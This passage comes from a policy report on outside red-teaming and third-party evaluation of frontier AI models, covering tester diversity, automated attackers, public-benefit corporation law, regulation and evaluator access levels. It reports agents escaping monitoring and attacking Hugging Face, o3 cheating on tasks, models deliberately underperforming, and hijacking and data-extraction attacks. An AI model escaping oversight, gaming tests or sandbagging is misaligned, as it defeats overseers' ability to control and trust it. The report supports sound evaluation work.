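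N × ab / (ab + c)

In the example, ab is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If c is also 0.12, the estimate is half the true number, as in the first row of the table. Some flaws are easier for almost everyone to find, so c will usually be above zero even for teams with little in common, and the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It is also rough, since 9 shared flaws instead of 12 would have given an estimate of 133, and 15 would have given 80.

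Flaws that neither team could ever find do not affect the overlap. If the model had another 50 flaws that appeared only in Khmer, and nobody on either team spoke Khmer, the estimate would still be 100.

Red teams seem to share blind spots. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared conversations from three red-teaming exercises with conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behavior. The exercises were Anthropic's from 2022, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and their own at Google DeepMind. The researchers sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 topics. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the user-flagged conversations, but less than 2% of those in each exercise. Users may have been complaining about useless answers more than dangerous ones, and the DeepMind testers were told to work on other subjects. Even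 so, hiring another similar red team would probably not have closed the gap.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute some of the clustering to testers being drawn to familiar or easy flaws, and warn that rewarding obvious harms makes it worse. They gave their own testers detailed instructions and randomly varied elements such as the rule to break and the group to target. Testers in the other two exercises had more freedom but did not search more widely. Open-ended instructions may therefore not be enough to produce a wide search, though the exercises differed in many other ways.

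### Do different testers find different flaws?

STAR is one of the few studies to measure whether a tester's identity matters. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. When testers tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group made half of the attempts and other people made the rest. The study separately compared how group members and outsiders rated the same kinds of conversation.

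Belonging to the group made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Group members got the model to break the targeted rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a gap that could easily be chance. Group members were more likely to judge that the model had broken the rule, doing so in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables show 38% or 39%.) Most of this gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes alone, the difference was not statistically significant. Group members were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

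A developer that recruits a varied group to write attacks but has its own staff judge the results may therefore lose much of the benefit. But the study could not show whether varied testers think to look for different things, because its instructions specified which rule and which group to target. All the participants lived in the United States and worked in English, and the experiment compared identities only by race and gender.

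In Singapore's challenge in November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias, first in English and then in a regional language. They had to act like ordinary users, not attackers. Human graders agreed with testers on 49.2% of the responses flagged in English and 67.2% of those flagged in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills and other factors could have affected the results.

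Some of the gap may also reflect the graders rather than the models. IMDA's people scored the English responses, while someone from each country scored the regional-language ones, and STAR suggests that local graders may be quicker to recognise bias. The challenge compared languages rather than kinds of tester, because the same testers did both parts.

The challenge has since moved on to data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract protected information from an app in English. The same app revealed the information in Khmer at the first simple question. This is one striking case among more than 80 participants, but a team without a Khmer speaker could not have found it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a fixed set of tests for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, also found that models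 struggle with culturally nuanced risks, though it did not compare testers.

Other work mostly assumes that variety helps. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three public exercises, including the one in Singapore. An American exercise in 2024 was open to any adult resident, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get three models to give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips and reveal film spoilers. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and rely too much on the developer's own categories of harm. They may well be right, but they do not report giving an in-house team the same task, and several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercises.

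CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined two software vulnerabilities with a hijacking of the AI agent, also lacks a comparison. OpenAI credits the team's mix of skills, and the attack did need both kinds of weakness. But the team also had early access to learn how the product worked, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. A team of traditional hackers with the same advantages might have found the combination too. CAISI (2025) confirmed the resulting security improvements but gave no evidence on whether such a team could have done so.

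The evidence for choosing testers who know the language or belong to the affected group is strongest for judging the model's responses. The evidence that they help find new flaws is mainly good examples. Hiring varied testers is still sensible because finding some flaws clearly requires a particular language or skill, but nobody has shown how much more a varied team finds for the same money.

### People and automated attackers

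A developer can also use an AI model to attack its models, which is much cheaper per attempt, and automated attackers have improved quickly. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to attack by playing against other models. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 competition on hijacking AI agents, removed the attacks that people had written, and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate of any method tested and did much better than the human red teamers.

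But people had designed those scenarios, so the experiment compared skill at a predefined task. A footnote in *GPT-Red* acknowledges that humans may find kinds of attack that the model never tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also describes manual testing as critical for finding new vulnerabilities.

Success rates are a poor way to compare human and automated attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and that an automated attacker may make far more attempts than a person. A fair comparison would have to give both the same time or budget, and would count the distinct flaws each finds as well as successful attempts.

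Lack of variety has been the main weakness of automated attackers. In 2024 OpenAI reported that they tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work. It tried to fix this by also rewarding the attacking model for differing from its earlier attempts. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) still found that attacks became less varied as training went on. Letting the defending model adapt delayed the decline, but the advantage had disappeared by the 24th round.

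Developers can also have the automated attacker imitate different people. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tried this with characters such as a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother. Personas of expert red teamers did well on both success and variety. Personas of ordinary users made the attacks more varied, but fewer succeeded than with no persona. The researchers warn that the characters could be stereotypes and fell far short of real expertise and experience, so a developer should not count simulated Khmer speakers as a substitute for real ones.

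Human attackers are also good at adapting to a particular target. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. Its staff and British red teamers then developed new attacks for the upgraded model, which succeeded much more often. A developer that had only rerun the old tests would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to hijacking.

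Large competitions bring in many human attackers at once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. With so many attempts, a single success means little, so the differences between models are more useful. The paper also reports that attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If testers are scarce, it may therefore be best to have them attack the most robust model first and then try their successful attacks on the others.

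For now, it makes sense to use automated attackers to search thoroughly for known types of flaw and to reserve human testers for unfamiliar risks and difficult judgements. GPT-Red's results suggest that developers will need to review this division of work regularly.

### What variety costs

A wider group produces work of uneven quality. VentureBeat reports that the 16 biosafety experts submitted 110 attempts on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In Singapore, graders rejected about 40% of what the visiting experts flagged. A later online round with 308 participants had almost the same rejection rate, so opening the exercise up did not obviously lower the quality of submissions. But the online participants produced fewer accepted findings each, averaging about six over 12 days, while the experts had about 30 each in half a day, by IMDA's count.

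STAR's participants spent 1,614 hours attacking the model and 1,622 hours judging the results, so a developer that budgets only for attackers will cover about half the work. Judging takes so long partly because people disagree. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and added another rating. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings because a majority vote can hide the objection of the only person who understood an insult.

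Duplicate findings raise the cost of testing, and adding testers will not help much if they all report the same easy flaw. The Singapore organisers gave bonus points for unique findings and for covering several categories of bias, which is a cheap way to encourage testers to look for different flaws. Some duplication is useful, however, because without it nobody can estimate how many flaws are left.

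The work can also harm the testers. They have to think like people who want to do damage and may spend hours reading and writing hateful or violent material. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. An ethics committee approved Google DeepMind's STAR study. Participants could take breaks and opt out of tasks, and they were paid at least a local living wage for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

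These precautions do not remove the trade-off between accurate judgements and testers' wellbeing. STAR suggests that members of a group are the best judges of hatred against it, but they are also the people whom the material hurts most. Developers could limit this harm by using automated filters for the obvious cases and sending group members only the ones that need their judgement. Weidinger and colleagues leave it to future research to compare testers' wellbeing under human and automated methods.

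A developer can recruit from many disciplines and still end up with people from one small professional circle. In earlier studies, according to STAR, most red teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. Few organisations do specialist evaluation. METR and Apollo Research both tested GPT-4o and o3, and both now have places in OpenAI's embedded programme. Early access also makes these testers better qualified for the next job, because they learn about new models before others do.

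Developers have good reasons to keep familiar evaluators, who start faster and need less supervision. But these evaluators may read the same papers, use similar tests and miss the same flaws. A developer could check by giving newcomers an area that its regular evaluators have already searched. If the newcomers find mostly new flaws, the regulars have missed a lot. If both groups find nearly the same flaws, the regulars may have been thorough, or the newcomers may have been too similar to them to find what they missed.

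## What public-benefit status and the law require

Developers have mostly used outside testers voluntarily, and they can stop unless something obliges them to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public-benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. This duty does not require the companies to let outsiders check whether their models are safe. Other laws and agreements come closer to requiring outside testing, though few yet make it mandatory.

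### What the Delaware statute requires

Both companies are Delaware corporations, so the Delaware Code's provisions on public benefit corporations (PBCs) apply to them. Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than shareholders, including an artistic, religious or technological one.

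Under Section 365, directors' central duty is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the certificate. The section does not set relative weights, so a board that nearly always favours profit may still comply.

Directors also have strong protection when someone challenges the balance they struck. A decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board reads and discusses a report from its own safety staff, then releases a model that no outsider has tested. The directors were informed, and many sensible people might have agreed with them, so a challenge would probably fail unless a director had a personal conflict of interest. Owning shares in the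 company does not by itself create a conflict. Directors also owe no duty under the benefit provisions to the people who are meant to benefit.

Under section 366, the company must send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, its standards for measuring progress, "objective factual information" based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore chooses the standards by which shareholders judge it. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

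The section mentions third parties only as an option. A company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws may require it to use a third-party standard or obtain periodic third-party certification. A PBC could use this option to commit itself to outside model testing, or it could choose a general certification of good corporate conduct, which it might earn without anyone testing a model.

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At a company worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need $10 billion in shares if it were private, but only $2 million if it were listed. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticised the company's restructuring. Many more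 shareholders may therefore soon be able to sue its directors. Customers and members of the public who own no shares cannot sue over the balance.

These sections don't require a PBC to let anyone outside the company test its products, so an AI developer could comply with all of them and do every safety test itself.

### Does the legal form matter anyway?

PBC status might still influence whether a developer uses outside testers. It could give directors more freedom to spend money on safety at shareholders' expense. A company that claims to benefit humanity might also want independent evidence for that claim, and its mission might attract evaluators who would not work with an ordinary company. But the label might also reassure people so much that they ask for less outside scrutiny.

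Comparing five large developers gives a rough check of these ideas. The last column lists examples rather than totals because the companies do not all report their outside testing the same way.

| Developer | Legal form | Special governance bodies | Examples of outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC since its founding in 2021 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors | British and American government institutes; METR; Accenture; bug bounties |
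| OpenAI | Delaware PBC since October 2025, under a nonprofit's control; previously a limited liability company under the same nonprofit | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Outside red teamers since 2022; government institutes; four embedded evaluators |
| Google | Ordinary corporation, part of Alphabet | Internal safety councils made up of staff | Britain's AISI tested Gemini 4 Argon |
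| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Oversight Board, which rules on social media content rather than AI models | Outside vendors helped red-team Llama 2 in 2023 |
| xAI | Ordinary for-profit company, now part of SpaceX; gave up benefit-corporation status in Nevada in 2024 | None announced | Pledge under the White House accord to use an outside auditor or evaluator |

The extra freedom PBC status gives directors to spend on safety probably makes little difference to testing. Directors of an ordinary corporation can already pay for outside tests if they think avoiding a disaster is good for the company in the long run. PBC status would help them more if they wanted to permanently abandon a profitable model and could not argue that shareholders would ever gain from the decision. A few weeks of outside testing is a much smaller sacrifice. Google, an ordinary corporation, lets a government institute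 test its models, and OpenAI began using outside red teamers three years before it became a PBC.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, but its largest step in opening up to outsiders, the embedded programme, came more than a year later. By then its agents had attacked Hugging Face and it had signed the White House accord. These events explain the timing better than its legal form does. If PBCs felt a strong need to prove their public benefit, OpenAI might have opened up sooner.

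A developer's public mission may well appeal to evaluators, many of whom work for nonprofits with similar aims. That appeal could come from the mission itself rather than from status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), since METR and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's models before it became a PBC, when it already had its mission and a nonprofit controlled it. Britain's AISI has tested models from PBCs and from Google, which isn't one, so access to a powerful model may matter more to evaluators than the developer's legal form.

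There is little sign that PBC status has deterred official scrutiny. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year as a PBC. A month later California sued OpenAI. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, which is enough to explain these actions. PBC status may even invite scrutiny by giving critics a stated mission to measure the company against. It could still reassure customers or investors, which we cannot rule out from the table.

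Five companies are too few to show that legal form affects how much outside testing a company uses. Even if it had no effect, the two PBCs would rank first and second in outside testing one time in ten by chance, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five.

The companies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of legal form. Worry about dangerous AI probably makes founders more likely both to choose the PBC form and to invite outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on AI for their income, whereas Google and Meta have huge advertising businesses. A company that changed its legal form for reasons unrelated to safety would be better evidence. xAI gave up its benefit status, but so early that there is hardly any earlier testing to compare with.

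### Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Committee

The special governance bodies matter more than the legal form because some of them can demand a review or stop a release.

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special class of shares lets them elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. If managers ignored an outside review that the Trust had requested, the trustees could in time elect directors who would take the review more seriously. But these powers come from Anthropic's own documents and policies, not from PBC law, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

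OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, included no such body. It proposed a typical PBC and a separate nonprofit that would do philanthropy. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit would have had no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated changes, and OpenAI made formal commitments to both states in October 2025.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) and can remove them. When those directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. This is stricter than the Delaware statute, which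 tells directors to balance the two. OpenAI agreed to write the rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's office also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC to give the Committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The Committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

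Neither state required OpenAI to use outside model testers. The California memorandum lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major corporate changes, such as a change of control over the PBC. The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish, at least once a year, a report on its progress towards the mission. This report is more frequent and more public than the statement Delaware law requires, but OpenAI can write it without an outside assessment.

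Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more data had caused delays many other times. He said nobody had resisted. Outside evaluators cannot stop a release themselves, but the Committee can act on what they find. His testimony does not show whether an outsider's findings led to any of the delays.

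The Committee's weakness is that it depends on OpenAI for information. Not For Private Gain notes that the Committee's members are part-time directors, with no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. It is unclear whether anyone told the Committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

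Outside evaluators could give the Committee a source of information that OpenAI's managers do not control. Transluce plans to send the Committee unredacted findings from its work at OpenAI. These findings would probably improve oversight more than another annual report.

The Committee is also part of a Foundation board that shares most of its directors with the PBC's board. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors who don't sit on the PBC's board within a year. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit from which METR grew. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation's other nine directors still sit on both boards. Directors responsible for the PBC's commercial success may find it hard to ignore profits when making safety decisions, even if the undertakings require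 them to.

Attorneys general have influence over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it, not because it is a PBC. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. No nonprofit controls Anthropic, so attorneys general do not have the same influence over its safety decisions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The undertakings look like an obvious basis for such a case, because the memorandum covers safety decisions and sends disputes to the San Francisco court where the state filed the suit.

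However, the state does not seem to rely on these undertakings. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance law, both of which apply to companies of any legal form. The opening allegations do not mention the memorandum, and neither do the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). California could still use the undertakings as evidence, but it can make both claims without proving that OpenAI broke them.

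The state argues instead that OpenAI misled people. The company had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its own policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack.

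If California wins, ordinary consumer law may do more than PBC law to make developers back up their safety claims. A company that wants to advertise good monitoring would have a strong reason to let an outsider check it first, because a false claim could be expensive. The same would be true of Google or Meta, which are not PBCs. But developers might also respond to the risk by saying less about safety instead of testing more.

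The state wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state considers risky. None of these remedies would by itself require OpenAI to admit an outside evaluator, though a court or a settlement could add one to check that OpenAI complies.

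### Rules that apply whatever the legal form

Several other rules and proposals deal directly with outside evaluation. They differ greatly in how much they require.

| Rule | Who must undergo examination | By whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign its safety chapter and whose models pose "systemic risk" | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | The underlying legal duties began in August 2025; EU enforcement powers followed in August 2026 |
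| California's SB 53 | Nobody; large developers must disclose how they use third parties | Whoever the developer chooses, if anyone | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody; large developers must mainly disclose safety practices and report incidents | Whoever the developer chooses, if anyone | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, voluntarily | An external auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026; signatories agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year |
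| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest developers of the most advanced models | Independent organisations with a government licence | Only if Congress passes it |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation in practice. The AI Act makes developers assess and reduce the most serious risks of their models, and signing the Code is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could end up covering many models, because specialist evaluators are few and the developer makes the first judgement about whether two models are similar.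 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could presumably comply by reporting that none were, but it would then have to explain that to customers and journalists. OpenAI has since asked California's governor to add independent audits to the law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

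Laws like this can also encourage developers to promise less. OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is an example, because breaking it could bring penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to working with third parties on evaluations and safeguard tests. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models OpenAI uses only internally, whereas the new one mostly covers models it releases. OpenAI has therefore made its stronger promises in the document with the weaker legal backing. California's suit could narrow that difference, because it treats failing to follow published safety policies as misleading the public.

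The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Under the New York law, the public will learn more about what developers do, but developers will not have to bring in an auditor.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed outside examination more directly. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm their systems caused. That protection would have given companies a reason to take part, but if a certifier were careless, victims could lose claims they would otherwise have won. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet standards of conduct, including rules on independence, but would not have required developers to hire an auditor. The legislative session for both bills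 ended in August 2026, so either bill lapsed if it had not passed by then. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, and developers working there should check the current text for any audit duty and its starting date.

The White House accord covers all five developers in the comparison table, whatever their legal form, as well as the chipmaker Nvidia. Its weakness is that nobody can take a signatory to court just for breaking it. But a company that publicly promises an outside audit and does not arrange one might face the same kind of claim California has made against OpenAI.

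### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would make outside examination a national requirement. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors want uniform standards instead of laws that differ from state to state.

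Fathom, a nonprofit, has long promoted a model in which the government would license competing organisations to verify that developers have adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work was poor. Fathom (2026) argues that verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. But developers could choose the verifier most likely to approve their models. The threat of losing a licence would discourage lenient verification only if the government can recognise poor work before it leads to a disaster, and there may be few warnings of a catastrophic risk. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems early.

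OpenAI supports mandatory third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer might prefer one federal rule to many state ones, and a duty that also binds its competitors puts it at less of a disadvantage than a promise it keeps alone.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

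## Setting access, time and security

Developers and outside testers have to agree on what the testers can see, how long they have and who keeps the test secure, whether the testing is voluntary or required by law. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by separating access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that none of these can fully replace another. For example, testers who have seen all the training data may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) if they cannot look inside the model.

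### What each level of access makes possible

The lowest level of access is the public product. Testers can find flaws in it and show what an ordinary user could get from it, but they cannot tell how capable the underlying model is because the product's safeguards block many requests. This access adds almost no risk, since anyone can sign up, but it comes too late to influence the release.

Higher usage limits let testers repeat a test often enough to trust the result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing no successes, but after 100 tries that chance is close to zero. Higher limits also create a risk of distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a copy. Google told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher limits than paying customers,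 but that their usage was still capped.

Testers can get closer to finding the most a model can do if they have a version with the safeguards off. They can also compare it with the normal version to measure how much the safeguards help. "Safeguards off" can mean that the developer has switched off the filters that screen requests and answers, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the model may still refuse because of its training. It can also mean a helpful-only model, which removes that obstacle too. Either version would be valuable to a criminal. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders were using its restricted Mythos Preview model through a vendor's systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). With the safeguards off, there is also less to stop the model itself from doing harm during a test.

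Seeing a model's reasoning helps testers tell whether it was unable to do a task, refused, or deliberately underperformed. However, the reasoning also helps anyone trying to copy the model, and it can mislead testers because models do not always write down everything that affects their answers.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on the tester's own examples. It can draw out abilities that no prompt would reveal, and it shows what a customer or thief could turn the model into. It is especially useful for models that users will be able to retrain. But the tester's data and methods amount to instructions for removing the safeguards, which would help an attacker if they leaked.

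Access to internals starts with the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. A tester who asks 100 times will get an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

A tester who can see the probabilities can read the 70% directly. This saves less effort on long tasks, where success depends on thousands of words. With deeper access, testers can study the model's activations, the signals inside it as it works, and may find dangerous abilities or signs of deception that do not appear in its answers. But probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and deeper access could help someone steal its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer can reduce this risk by letting testers run their analyses on its own servers.

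Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried full access to a closed model's internals, so the evidence for such access came from models with public weights. That may be changing, as Goodfire now analyses OpenAI's models during training.

Finally, training records and internal documents help testers explain their results and check the developer's claims. For example, GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in code, but the drawing is less impressive if its training data contained many similar ones. Full reports of internal tests can also reveal weak methods or results that the developer left out. Sharing these materials could help competitors build a similar model, perhaps because an evaluator who works for several companies unintentionally passes ideas between them. Developers can share much less. When METR tested GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI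 confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

### Access levels and the risk matrix

Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three levels, which they match to terms in the EU Code:

- AL1, or "best practice", gives testers the model's answers and reasoning, versions without safeguards, and basic information. It suits minor updates and models that pose little risk.
- AL2, or "the state of the art", adds fine-tuning, probabilities and detailed descriptions of the developer's tests. It suits models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
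- AL3, or "more innovative", adds full access to internals and complete internal test reports. It suits cases where the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation.

They think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. The match to the Code is their own interpretation, and they based the levels on what companies had made public.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine the dangers more closely in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on the views of 39 experts. Their access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that access is a main route for the attack, "medium" that it makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it helps only indirectly.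 The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they gave no rating.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
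| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could use it to alter how the model behaves for everyone. But the simplest access, where testers see only the model's answers, is also rated high-risk for getting past safeguards, so a developer cannot relax security there either. The evaluator's findings need protection too, because an attacker could use them to find the model's weaknesses.

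These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues expect to revise as evidence accumulates. They are most useful for choosing precautions. For example, a developer worried about theft might keep the weights on its own servers, and one worried about leaked findings should ask how the evaluator stores its transcripts.

Hurel and colleagues borrowed the three levels from Charnock and colleagues, but their definitions differ. Charnock and colleagues include the model's raw reasoning and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both in AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore lead to a dispute, and it would be safer to list each item.

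### How long testers get

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include this period even in their lowest level of access. Developers have often allowed much less. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, and SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute compared companies in November 2025 by the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release:

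| Developer and model | Longest access before release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks |

The companies reported these figures themselves, and other evaluators may have had much less time. xAI reported the longest period but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot judge how well they used the time.

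Evaluators given three weeks or less usually rely on tests they already have. They rarely have time to design new ones, adapt their software to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it caught the model cheating on some tasks, but described its evaluation as preliminary because it had little time and had used only simple software to help the model work. METR expected that more effort would draw out better performance.

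A short test can therefore support the claim that a model has a dangerous ability, but not the claim that it lacks one. If testers find such an ability and can reproduce it, the length of the test hardly matters. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find the ability if it existed.

Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, a week of testing has a 30% chance of revealing it. After a week without a finding, the chance that the model has the ability is still:

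(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

Now suppose that a month of testing has an 80% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it. A month without a finding lowers the chance that the model has it to about 17%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a clean result from a rushed test should barely change anyone's mind. Testers can honestly report only that they did not find the ability with the methods and time they had.

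Longer tests require more support from the developer's staff and may delay a launch, and the model may have changed by the time the results arrive. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better information or access to probabilities could partly make up for a short test. But they also note that rushed evaluators may have no time to read what they receive, so the developer should send the documents before the testing period starts.

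### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions. If those questions end up in a model's training data, it can score well by repeating memorized answers. Questions about weapons or hacking might also be dangerous in themselves.

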